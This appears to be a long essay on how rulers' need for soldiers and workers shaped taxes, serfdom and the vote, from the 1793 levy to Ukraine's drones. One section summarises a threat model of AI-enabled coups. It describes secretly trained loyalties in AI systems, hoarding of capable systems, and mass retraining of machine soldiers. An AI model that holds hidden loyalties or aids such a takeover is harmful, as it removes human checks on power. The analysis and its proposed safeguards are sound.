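On 23 August 1793, with foreign armies on French soil, the revolutionary government in Paris declared a *levée en masse*, or mass levy. It called up unmarried men aged 18 to 25 and made everyone else liable to support the war. Many historians date the mass army from this decree, reasoning that men who felt they belonged to a nation would fight in numbers that kings could never raise. Eloranta and Hoffman's *Cliometric Approaches to War* also treats the wars of the Revolution and Napoleon as changing the nature of warfare.

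Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, tested this explanation against one based on transport. They collected army sizes for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and analysed 443 country-years of war, counting each country once for every year it was fighting.

| Century | Average army in a war year | Average share of population | Largest army |
|---|---|---|---|
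| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% | 362,000 |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% | 732,000 |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% | 2,000,000 |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% | 12,500,000 |

Armies grew in every century, but until the 20th they grew only about as fast as populations. Onorato and colleagues compared each country with itself before and after three dates. After 1789, any increase in army size was within the margin of error. After 1859, when France first used railways heavily in a war, armies averaged 2 million more men, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became practical, armies shrank by 1.2 million men and the share fell by 2 percentage points. France's revolutionary levy was a one-off, and Napoleon went back to an older kind of conscription, in which a rich man could pay someone to go in his place.

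Food explains much of this. Suppose a wagon can carry a tonne, travels 20 kilometres a day, and is pulled by four horses that each eat 10 kilograms a day. A round trip to an army 200 kilometres away takes 20 days, so the horses' feed takes up 800 kilograms of the load, leaving 200 for bread. At 250 kilometres, there is no room for bread. Large armies therefore lived off the land they marched through, and Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. A train could carry hundreds of tonnes over the same distance in a day. In 1870 the railways of Prussia and its German allies took about 460,000 men to the French frontier in 18 days.

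In the data, each extra thousand kilometres of track is associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. Governments that expected war mostly took over existing lines instead of adding to them, which is evidence against the idea that countries built more railways because they wanted big armies. Big armies also required enough men. HistoryNet explains the supply of men by pointing to population growth that began in the 18th century, and to work animals and machines that reduced the need for human muscle.

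Railways made peasants more valuable as soldiers because an army could now feed and use them, roughly as the spinning machine had made handloom weavers more valuable. Later weapons reduced the value of mass armies, as the power loom had reduced the value of weavers. Radar, lasers and satellites let a country deliver explosives accurately from far away, which made a crowd of soldiers a target. By the late 1970s, Soviet planners already feared that American precision weapons would wreck their plan to push a mass army quickly across Europe.

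The evidence on missiles is weaker than the evidence on railways. Great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and replacing cruise missiles with nuclear weapons in the analysis gives much the same results, so nobody can tell from these data which weapon mattered. The results also depend a good deal on the two world wars.

### What soldiers got in return

Rulers who needed men and money for war had to get them from people who were reluctant to give them up. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that many European political institutions came out of this struggle, although neither side was trying to design a constitution. A king who seized taxes by force faced revolts and evasion, so it was often easier to bargain. Subjects who paid gained concessions such as an assembly that had to consent to new taxes, or courts that limited what officials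 could take.

How much a ruler conceded to his people depended on where else he could get money and soldiers. Rulers of rich trading cities borrowed from merchants and had to listen to them. Russia's tsars had little commerce to tax, so they relied on landlords to extract resources from the peasants, and made their concessions to the landlords. A ruler with money could also hire foreigners. Onorato and colleagues cite estimates that half of the Dutch Republic's soldiers were foreign, as were more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command in some battles of the Thirty Years War. Tilly's earlier essay, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), argues that many newer states got their weapons and training from foreign patrons, never had to bargain with their own people for them, and ended up with armies that overshadowed every other institution. Cheap military robots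 could let many more rulers build up military force without bargaining with their people.

Mass conscription let ordinary people argue that if the state could conscript a poor man's sons, it should also conscript a rich man's wealth. Scheve and Stasavage argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that this demand, more than the spread of voting or the rise of workers' parties, produced steeply progressive taxation. The top rate of income tax in the United States rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918, and Britain's rose from about 8 percent to about 52 percent during the First World War. Countries that did not mobilise raised theirs far less. A paper by Juliana Londoño Vélez, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), reaches a similar conclusion for wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served.

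The evidence counts against the obvious rival explanation, that poorer men got the vote and used it to tax the rich. According to *Taxation as Compensation*, the New Rambler Review's review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book, the average top income tax rate in 1900 was lower in the advanced economies where all men could vote than in those where not all men could. Top rates also did not rise significantly in the ten years after a country adopted universal male suffrage. Scheve and Stasavage's 2015 slides, *Taxing the Rich*, chart average top rates of income and inheritance tax from 1800 to 2013.

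A harder objection is that governments fighting a world war also need enormous sums, and rich people have the money. Comparing countries that mobilised with those that did not cannot easily separate the need for soldiers from the need for cash. Top tax rates are also only a rough guide to what rich people pay. Conscripts had a strong claim, but it did not always lead to higher taxes on the rich. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass war raised those taxes only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. The rich expect to lose property in a war, which gives them their own reason to want lower taxes.

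The argument linking military service to votes is more theoretical. *War and endogenous democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) starts from the fact that many extensions of the franchise came during or just after major wars. An elite can force conscripts to the front, but it cannot easily make them fight well. It could promise them land or benefits afterwards, but once the war is over it has an incentive to break the promise. Giving soldiers the vote makes the promise believable, because they can vote for the benefits themselves.

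The timing partly supports them. In cross-country data, conscription makes it more likely that a country will extend the vote, but only during wars, while the conscripts are mobilised. Conscription has no visible connection with other aspects of democracy. (Revolt is a competing explanation for the same reforms.)

But many states with conscription stayed autocratic. In Onorato and colleagues' data, Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1813, Austria in 1868, Japan in 1873 and Russia in 1874, while Britain and the United States waited until 1916 and 1917. If conscription reliably produced democracy, the first four should have democratized before Britain and the United States. Stalin's Soviet Union later fielded one of the largest armies in history without conceding free elections.

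Some of these rulers rewarded service in other ways. Chinese peasants who joined the Communist army in the 1940s did so after land reform had abolished the landlords' privileges. Equal treatment may have mattered more to them than a vote, which they were not offered. Other rulers relied more on punishment. Modest evidence suggests that consent helped. Democracies mobilised a share of their population about 1.3 percentage points higher than other great powers did, though their armies were not clearly larger. Voters may fight more willingly, or governments desperate for soldiers may extend the vote. Either way, the need for soldiers strengthened people's position but did not determine what they got, and rulers who could easily coerce them gave less.

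### When soldiers and police refuse

Rulers also need people to enforce their orders at home. This takes fewer people than a great war, but the people who do it can bring down a government much faster.

In late February 1917, by the old Russian calendar, soldiers in Petrograd fired on crowds protesting over bread and the war. The next morning one regiment mutinied rather than go out again, and within days most of the garrison had joined it. The tsar abdicated that week. In February 1979 Iran's generals declared the army neutral between the revolution and the government the shah had left behind, and that government fell the same day.

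In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to remove a government or expel an occupier. Of the mainly nonviolent campaigns, 53 percent succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Part of their explanation is that soldiers and police are more likely to change sides when they face a large peaceful crowd, which may include their relatives and isn't shooting at them. The comparison probably overstates the effect of nonviolence, since people may be more willing to protest peacefully where the army is already wavering.

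One person's refusal usually achieves little. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and his troops went in under other officers. A court martial sent him to prison for five years. The tsar could not replace a whole garrison in this way, just as the bakery's owner would find it harder to replace all five bakers than one.

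Rulers take this into account when they choose soldiers and police. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy, which rules a mostly Shia population, has long recruited police from Pakistan and other countries. Foreign police are less likely to have relatives in the crowds they confront. But such forces cost money, and it is hard to find enough outsiders to police a large country.

### Machines that obey

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this limit. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody. Military robots and AI officials could do that work instead. In their account, a head of state might openly demand systems loyal to him personally, or someone at the company that builds them might secretly train a loyalty into them. A small group might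 also keep the most capable systems to itself and plan a takeover with help that nobody else could match.

Partial automation is enough for this. Suppose a ruler needs 50,000 soldiers to control his capital. He has 100,000, but only one in twenty would fire on a crowd, which leaves him 5,000 reliable men. If machines let each man do the work of ten, those 5,000 are enough, and he can hold the capital even if the other 95,000 refuse.

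Machines could also be built to refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow the law rather than any one person, and that independent experts should inspect them for hidden loyalties. A robot army trained this way might even be a better check on a ruler than a human one, because it would have no career to protect and would not need to wait and see whether others were refusing. But identical copies can be retrained together. A ruler who wants 100,000 soldiers to obey an illegal order has to persuade or frighten a great many of them, while with 100,000 machines he needs only the cooperation of whoever controls the software.

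Some people would still have to maintain the machines, and they could refuse to work. But a few hundred technicians are much easier to select, pay well and watch than a garrison. This argument is a forecast, and its central assumption is that machines can do the work of soldiers and police without large numbers of people to support them.

### The people behind Ukraine's drones

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of that assumption. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov credited drones with 95 percent of battlefield strikes and called for an "Army of Robots". The Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform reported in October that the drone units of the Ground Forces account for up to 80 percent of hits on enemy soldiers and for 70 percent of reconnaissance. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service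 of Radio Free Europe, reported in June that the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch, had 2.5 percent of the armed forces' personnel and made 35 percent of the hits on enemy targets.

The percentages differ partly because they count different things, and many drone crews serve in ordinary brigades rather than in the separate branch. Taken literally, the last figure means each member of that branch accounts for about 21 times as many hits as the average person in the rest of the armed forces. That ratio needs some discounting, because the figures come from people who want more money for drones, and drones film their own hits, which makes them easier to count than artillery hits. The rest of the armed forces also includes cooks, medics and mechanics, whose jobs don't involve firing at targets.

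It also includes the infantry. President Zelensky put the armed forces at 880,000 people in January 2025. At that size, the 2.5 percent would be 22,000 people, and the other 858,000 would still be doing work that Ukraine considered worth the enormous cost. The armed forces also need people to make their weapons, and in 2024 the minister for strategic industries said that Ukraine's defence industry employed about 300,000.

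Drone units need many people. The pilot of a small attack drone usually works with someone who prepares the explosives and someone who watches the target through a second drone. Stanovych (2026) reports in *Second drone brigade in two months* that Ukraine was forming its 446th Unmanned Systems Brigade and, according to unofficial sources, already recruiting for it. The pilots' skill also matters. In June Ukraine concentrated its best drone units against the supply lines to Crimea, and Korshak (2026) wrote in *Meet the Elite Ukrainian Drone Units* that probably no army had ever faced so many skilled drone pilots. Their skill would hardly have mattered if the drones could have found and attacked the fuel trucks by themselves.

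Machines have taken over some of the infantry's work, mostly because there aren't enough infantry. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes a front line that machines increasingly hold for an outnumbered army. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade had already attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones, operated from a distance. A robot that carries ammunition forward or guards a trench with a machine gun replaces a soldier in a job that often kills people. But in April 2024, when drones were already widespread, Ukraine lowered its minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25, an unpopular measure that the government would have avoided if machines could have held the line.

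The software has mainly taken over the end of the flight. Jamming often cuts the radio link as a drone nears its target, so the pilot now selects the target and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that this could raise the share of drones hitting their targets from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent. A hundred hits would then take about 130 flights instead of 500 to 1,000, which saves drones and pilots' time, both of which the army is short of. A person still chooses what to hit, and greater autonomy remains largely a plan. The Ukrainian military regards faster innovation, including in AI and autonomous systems, as crucial for 2027, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*.

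By late 2026, drones do most of the killing in Ukraine, and the country still cannot find enough soldiers. Drones have made each soldier more effective, but they have not removed the need for an army.

### Which human is in control

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

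China's account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, but the article mentions no agreement about weapons. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It seems unlikely to become a treaty, since Trump was rejecting global regulation of AI at the same time (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

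Bessent's narrower version would allow a great deal. A drone could pick its own targets in a small skirmish, because that isn't a major operation, and a human could launch a large attack and leave the rest to software.

A strict rule would stop machines from starting a war on their own, which is well worth doing, but even that rule would not preserve the check that brought down the tsar. A president who personally approves every strike would fully comply, and nobody below him would need to agree. The Petrograd garrison mattered because thousands of people had to be willing to carry out the order. Neither government's account covers police work at home.

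### Factories in place of people

A large population was never enough to win wars by itself. China, with several hundred million people, lost the First Opium War to Britain in 1842 because British steamships and guns were better. But industrial war still needed people to make the weapons as well as to use them. In the Second World War the United States built about 300,000 military aircraft, far more than Germany and Japan combined, and its factories needed millions of workers, many of them women who took over jobs from men at the front.

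Drones make manufacturing more important to military strength, relative to the number of soldiers. Ukraine uses up millions of them and depends heavily on Chinese factories for motors, batteries and other parts. A country that makes such parts cheaply has a military advantage that doesn't come from its number of young men. For now, though, most of that advantage still depends on workers. Anthropic estimates that robots do only 0.3 percent of American work more cheaply than people.

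But that figure may be a poor guide to armies. An army might buy a robot that costs five times as much as a soldier, even though a factory wouldn't buy one that costs five times as much as a welder. Ukraine pays 15 million hryvnias, roughly $350,000, to the family of each soldier killed, and a government that loses too many soldiers may also lose power. Rulers therefore have reason to replace soldiers well before owners find it profitable to replace welders, as long as the machines can do the job.

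Machines may also be able to replace police before they can replace soldiers. An enemy army jams radio links, shoots down drones and changes its tactics every few months, which is why Ukraine still needs so many skilled people. Unarmed protesters can do little of this, so a machine that would be nearly useless at the front might be good enough to clear a crowd from a square.

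## Scarce workers: plague, serfdom and slavery

The Black Death, an epidemic of bubonic plague, reached Sicily in October 1347 and England in June 1348. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama estimate in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (2020) that it killed about 40 percent of people in Europe and about 55 percent in England. It left fields, ploughs and barns intact, so the average English survivor had more than twice as much land and equipment to work with. Landowners had no machines to replace the dead, and they had rarely needed workers so badly. In England, workers eventually got higher pay and most serfs became free, but in much of eastern Europe, landowners short of workers made free peasants into serfs.

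### England after the plague

Wages did not rise at once. Crops rotted with nobody to harvest them, and prices rose by 27 percent in two years, so real wages fell by about a fifth. In 1349 the government also ordered workers to accept their pre-plague wages, and in 1351 Parliament reinforced this ordinance with the Statute of Labourers. According to Jedwab and colleagues, these controls held money wages down through most of the 1350s, then gradually lost their effect. Real wages climbed until the middle of the 15th century and fell back only as the population recovered.

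The statute failed largely because each landowner could gain by breaking it. Suppose a reaper's legal wage is 3 pence a day, and he can save grain worth 10 pence a day. Landowners as a group do best if they all pay 3 pence. But a landowner whose wheat is about to spoil would rather pay 6 than lose it, especially if his neighbour is offering 5. Jedwab and colleagues quote the historian Samuel Cohn, who wrote that workers "calculated that it was more profitable to risk low fines" and sign better contracts. Even with Parliament on their side, the landowners could not stop bidding against one another, although Adam Smith thought masters could combine more easily than workmen.

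Serfdom declined too. A serf was a peasant who was legally tied to an estate and owed its lord labour or fees. In 1300 about half of the English, some 2 million people, were serfs. By 1400 there were about a million, and by 1500 only a few thousand. Mark Bailey, who studied the records of 28 manors, concluded that serfs escaped mostly by moving away, more than through formal grants of freedom or organised resistance. Lords with empty farms needed tenants and had little reason to ask whether a newcomer had been another lord's serf.

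Workers probably gained less than the wage figures suggest. The figures are daily rates from large building projects and large farms, and they don't show how many days people worked. Official holidays falling on weekdays and Saturdays rose from 20–27 a year to about 40. Some historians take this as a sign that workers could afford more leisure, but John Hatcher doubts that the average farm labourer could find steady work at the high recorded rates.

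Real wages in Cairo fell for about a century after the plague. Stuart Borsch attributes this to Egypt's reliance on irrigation works that took a great many people to maintain. With too few people, the works decayed and fields flooded. English farms relied on rain, so the survivors there could abandon the worst land and farm the rest. A shortage of workers therefore helps those who remain only if they can keep production going.

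### Why eastern lords could tighten their grip

Historians call the spread of serfdom in eastern Europe after 1500 the *second serfdom*, although in many places it was the first. It lasted into the 19th century. The economist Evsey Domar thought scarce labour caused it. In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), he argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, though any two can.

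Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on land that anyone may farm. A landowner who wants the family to work for him has to let them keep about 100 sacks, or they will leave and farm for themselves, so he earns nothing from owning land. But if the government forbids them to leave, and they can survive on 50 sacks, he can take the other 50. This fits Domar's observation that Russian serfs survived, and even grew in number, while working half the time or less for themselves.

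His main case was Russia. From the late 15th century, Moscow fought long wars that it could not pay for out of taxes, so it gave its soldiers estates to live off. Then the conquest of the Volga, which began in 1552, opened up better land, and peasants left central Russia in large numbers. Magnates attracted many who stayed by offering them protection and privileges. The soldiers could not match these offers and pressed the government to stop peasants from moving. Russian peasants, who had been free before 1550, were serfs a hundred years later.

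The American North also had plenty of land, but it became a region of family farms. Domar accepted that his theory could not explain such differences without politics, because a government has to be willing to restrict people's freedom to move. He also admitted that his hypothesis did little to explain England after the Black Death, where land was suddenly plentiful and serfdom collapsed. He suggested that the plague had hit some estates much harder than others, so the landowners who had lost most of their workers wanted peasants to be free to move. England before the plague is also hard to explain with his theory, because he expected serfdom to fade where people were plentiful and cheap to hire, yet half of the English were serfs in 1300.

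The historian Robert Brenner rejected this approach in 1976. He argued that scarcity could not be the explanation, because labour had become scarce in both western and eastern Europe, but serfdom had collapsed in the west and grown in the east. He thought the outcome depended on the relative power of lords and peasants, and especially on how well peasants could organise. Villages in western Germany had long managed their common fields together and had won rights from their lords. He thought villages were weaker east of the Elbe, where lords had directed much of the medieval settlement.

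Brenner was right that scarcity alone did not decide the outcome. But what happened on Bailey's manors is evidence against peasant organisation as the main cause in England, since serfs who left one family at a time didn't need to organise. Brenner's explanation is also hard to test, because peasants' strength can easily be inferred from the fact that they won. A fair test needs a measure of their strength from before the struggle, and historians disagree about how weak the eastern villages were.

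Rulers' need for soldiers may explain part of the difference. The political scientist Margaret Peters, whose work Jedwab and colleagues describe, argues that nobles all over Europe wanted serfdom after the plague. Western rulers increasingly paid for standing armies with taxes and loans, so they could refuse. Rulers who still relied on nobles to fight for them agreed to serfdom.

### A model of forced labour

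Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, combined the two effects of scarcity in one model. An employer chooses how much to spend on coercion, which could mean armed guards, confiscated papers or a friendly judge. A worker who refuses his terms gets:

ū − g

Here ū (u-bar) is what she could get elsewhere, and *g* is the harm the employer can do to her before she gets away. He only has to offer her enough to make staying better than leaving, which is worth ū − *g* to her. If *g* rises, he can therefore cut the reward he pays her for good results by the same amount. This saves him more if she works hard, because hard workers get good results, and so earn the reward, more often. An employer who wants more effort from a worker therefore also wants to use more coercion.

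How much of both he wants depends on a simple difference:

P × x − ū

P is the price of what she produces and *x* is how much she produces when the work goes well. If coercion costs the same as before, the employer uses more of it when this difference grows. Scarcity of workers raises both parts. Fewer workers grow less grain, which makes grain more expensive and each worker more valuable to hold on to. But towns and other farms are short of workers too, so she could also earn more elsewhere. In an example with invented numbers:

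| | Value of her work (P × x) | What she could get elsewhere (ū) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| After it, with thriving towns nearby | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| After it, with few towns and foreign buyers for grain | 15 | 7 | 8 |

Coercion falls in the second row and rises in the third, though workers are scarcer in both. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is roughly how western and eastern Europe came to differ. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns for serfs to flee to, and it was selling grain to western Europe. Their explanation fits what historians know, but they did not measure the difference in either region, so it shows only that the two outcomes are consistent with each other.

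In an ordinary labour market, a worker usually does better with a more productive employer, who can afford to pay more. In this model, a coerced worker does worse, because a more productive employer has more to gain from forcing her to work. American cotton is a real example. Domar noted that Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a 1790s machine that separated the fibre from the seeds, greatly increased the profits of slavery. The number of slaves in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. The gin made slaves' work more valuable, as the spinning machine did for handloom weavers, but only the weavers could charge more as a result.

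The model assumes that employers do not compete for workers who are already under their control. This assumption fits a plantation better than England in the 1370s, when lords were taking in one another's serfs. The model also leaves out how employers get laws and courts on their side.

### What happened when sugar lost its value

The British Caribbean offers a test of these ideas, because its planters did control the laws and courts. Britain freed the slaves there on 1 August 1838. In many colonies, more than half of the freed people had left the plantations by early autumn, though many came back within months because they could not find other work. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2015) follows wages and imprisonment in 14 of these colonies until 1913.

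Wages jumped after emancipation, but by 1848 they had fallen back to their earlier level. Planters had learned to use the law to close off alternatives to plantation work. They wanted workers for about 90 hours a week at harvest time, and people with their own farms would not work those hours. Colonial police and courts evicted and jailed former slaves who farmed abandoned estates or government land. In a 1954 passage that VoxEU quotes, the economist W. Arthur Lewis observed that influential plantation owners were often "turning the peasants off their lands". In the model's terms, this lowered what workers could get if they refused plantation work.

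By 1913, sugar was worth a quarter of what it had been in 1838. Across the 14 colonies, wages and sugar prices were uncorrelated, even though growing sugar takes a lot of labour and wages should have fallen with the price. Dippel and colleagues explain this by two effects that roughly cancelled out. Cheaper sugar reduced the demand for workers, but it also left planters with less money for controlling the government and less to gain from doing so.

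| | Wages | Imprisonment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Colonies where sugar stayed dominant | down 24% | |
| Colonies where sugar collapsed | up 20% | down 53% |

Barbados and the Virgin Islands show the contrast most clearly. Barbados was so well suited to sugar that sugar still made up 85 percent of its exports 30 years after emancipation. Planters there owned nearly all the land, so former slaves had almost nowhere else to go. In the Virgin Islands, hurricanes destroyed the plantations, and sugar was too cheap to justify rebuilding them. Many planters left, and former slaves raised livestock on small plots of their own. Within 20 years, wages in the Virgin Islands had risen 2.7-fold relative to those in Barbados.

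Something else might have both weakened the planters and raised wages, in which case the decline of sugar would explain less of the rise. To check this, Dippel and colleagues predicted the decline of sugar from hurricanes and the land's suitability for sugar, which neither workers nor planters controlled. The results barely changed. Hurricanes could still affect wages in other ways, such as by driving people off the island, and prison figures include ordinary criminals. But these problems would not easily explain why wages rose most where the main employers were going out of business.

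Coercion was milder in Britain itself, but until 1875 a worker who broke a contract could face criminal charges. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, found that employers prosecuted more workers when demand for textiles, iron or coal rose, which is when workers had most reason to leave for better pay. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in the counties with the most prosecutions. This evidence is weaker than that from the Caribbean. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced the original results but found them robust in only half of the further checks they ran.

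### Needed, and worse off for it

In Emerson's terms, workers gain power over owners when they are scarce, but owners who badly need workers can regain the advantage by taking away the workers' alternatives. Russian landowners and Caribbean planters did this because they needed people. The English landowners who passed the Statute of Labourers tried the same thing but failed because their workers could still go elsewhere.

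Being needed sometimes kept people alive. During the Black Death, Christians blamed Jews for the plague, and killed or expelled about half of the Jewish communities in Europe. In a study of 124 cities, Jedwab and colleagues found that such attacks were less likely where the plague had killed more people. They think survivors in these cities had more need of Jewish merchants, doctors and moneylenders. These cities may also have had fewer people left to form a mob. But the protection was stronger where Jews were known to lend money, and disappeared where there were other lenders nearby, which fits the economic explanation better.

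So the end of owners' dependence on workers would remove a reason to protect people and also a reason to hold them captive. Domar described the second effect in crowded farming societies. When workers are so plentiful that a free man's wage barely keeps him alive, owning him saves nothing, and serfs and slaves "become free provided they stay poor." Full automation could have a similar effect without any growth in population, since nobody has much to gain from forcing people to do work that machines do more cheaply. When planters in the Virgin Islands stopped needing their former slaves, those former slaves prospered compared with those in Barbados, living on land the planters no longer wanted.

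## Why elites conceded schools and votes

Unlike the planters who left the Virgin Islands, who gave up land they no longer wanted, European elites in the 19th century gave up things they still valued. In 1830 at most 3 percent of people in England could vote, and the government spent almost nothing on teaching the poor to read. By 1918 nearly all British men could vote, and their children had free, compulsory schools that richer taxpayers helped fund. *Gradual Disempowerment* traces both changes to the state's dependence on its people. War aside, elites might have made these concessions because they feared ordinary people, or because educated workers made them richer.

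### A promise that outlasts the crisis

A rich minority that extends the vote can expect the new voters to tax it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites accepted this because they feared a revolution and had nothing else to offer that people would believe.

In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. In most years the poor cannot organise a revolt. Occasionally an event such as a recession or a lost war gives them the chance, and everyone can see that they have it. The elite then decides whether to extend the vote and, if it doesn't, how much to tax itself for the benefit of the poor. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy and leaves the rich with nothing. If the elite has extended the vote, the poor majority sets the tax from then on.

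Suppose nine families in ten are poor and earn 10 a year, and the tenth is rich and earns 110, so the average is 20. Taxes cannot exceed 40 percent, because at higher rates the rich would move their property into uses the government can't tax. The government shares the revenue equally among all families. A revolution would destroy 46 percent of output, and the poor would divide the rest.

| | Poor family's yearly income | Rich family's yearly income |
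|---|---|---|
| Elite rules, no tax | 10 | 110 |
| Elite rules, 40 percent tax | 14 | 74 |
| Democracy | 14 | 74 |
| After a revolution | 12 | 0 |

Both groups would prefer either democracy or a lasting 40 percent tax under elite rule to revolution. But suppose the chance to revolt comes one year in fifty. Once it has passed, nothing makes the elite keep paying the tax, and the poor know this. If the poor received transfers only in years when they could revolt, their income would average about 10.1 in the long run, compared with 12 after a revolution, so they revolt while they can. The elite can prevent this only by giving the poor the vote, which lets them set the tax every year.

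If the chance comes three years in four, the elite will have to pay in most years, so people can believe its promise. A tax of about 27 percent in the dangerous years brings the poor's average income to 12, and the elite stays in power. Well-organised poor people may therefore be *less* likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, introduced social insurance under Bismarck while parliament still could not appoint ministers.

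In *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected the original proof, which fails in some cases where crises are neither rare nor frequent. In those cases, people who expect to get the vote at the next crisis may accept a transfer at this one, which gives the elite a reason to keep postponing reform. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the correction, treats democratization as a matter of degree. This fits Britain, which extended the vote to all adults through five acts between 1832 and 1928.

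Politicians' statements at the time often fit the theory. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first of those acts, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Swedish Conservatives gave way in 1918, after revolutions in Russia and Germany and amid workers' protests at home.

The model fits the new voters' behavior less well. In the model, they raise taxes to the limit at once. British taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, but the main welfare reforms came only after 1906. Universal male suffrage also did not quickly raise top tax rates in Scheve and Stasavage's data. One reason may be that elites often kept an upper house that could block taxes, which would make the vote a weaker commitment than it is in the model.

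### Revolutions next door

The theory is hard to test because nobody recorded how frightened governments were, and because a slump can cause both riots and reform. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, therefore measured the threat to each government by revolutions in other countries. News of a revolution abroad could encourage radicals and alarm their rulers. In March 1848 the king of Denmark watched revolution spread across central Europe, and he promised reform when a crowd gathered outside his palace.

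Aidt and Jensen compared 16 major revolutionary events between 1820 and 1938 with the share of men who could vote in 12 western European countries. Each additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in that share. In a separate analysis of when reforms happened, an additional revolution raised the odds of reform by 75 percent, which would increase a 5 percent chance of reform in a given year to about 8 percent.

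Liberal ideas cross borders, so elites might have been persuaded by them rather than frightened by revolutions. Aidt and Jensen counted prominent liberal writers in each country and found that they had no clear effect on the vote. They also allowed for anything that affected all of Europe in the same year, which made the estimated effects of revolutions slightly smaller and some of them less certain. But in their analysis of when reforms happened, reforms abroad also made reform at home more likely, so some governments may have copied their neighbours. Including reforms abroad reduced the estimated effect of revolutions.

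In their version of the theory, an elite that can put down a revolt compares the cost of repression with everything it would lose under democracy from then on. In the example above, a rich family loses 36 a year. If it values each year's loss 5 percent less than the previous year's, the total is worth 720 today, or six and a half years' income. Conceding the vote is cheaper only if repression would cost more than that, which makes it less surprising that so many governments chose repression. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest in *Democratization or Repression* that people may take smaller concessions as a sign of weakness and demand more.

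### The Swing riots

Farm labourers rioted across southern and eastern England from August 1830. They burned haystacks and smashed the threshing machines that were taking away their winter work. They signed many of their threatening letters with the name of a mythical Captain Swing. Most of the riots fell between two general elections, and the second, in 1831, was effectively a referendum on extending the vote.

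Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. After allowing for earlier election results and local conditions, they found that each extra riot nearby added 0.47 percentage points to the share of seats won by Whigs and Radicals, the supporters of reform. That share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Aidt and Franck credit the riots with about half of the rise. But the average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which by their estimate would add 4.5 points, or about a third of the rise. Their other methods give effects two to five times as large. One of these uses walking time to Sevenoaks, the village in Kent where the riots began, to predict where they spread.

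The riots were not correlated with the results of the 1830 election, most of which came before the unrest, so rioters had not simply chosen places that already favoured reform. Riots more than 50 kilometres away had no clear effect on voting in 1831, so voters seem to have reacted to violence close to home.

The rioters did not get the concession that the model predicts. Troops put down the riots, and courts had 19 people hanged and sent nearly 500 to Australia. The Great Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote to more property owners, which raised the electorate from 2–3 percent of England's population to 4–6 percent. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, such a small extension is useless because the poor remain a minority of voters and still cannot set the tax. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped the Act would separate the poor from the radical politicians who might have led them. In Emerson's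 terms, the Act prevented a coalition from forming.

In March 1831 the reform bill passed its first major vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301, so almost any influence on members could have decided it. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied that vote and found that peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform mattered, in addition to fear.

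### What employers wanted from schools

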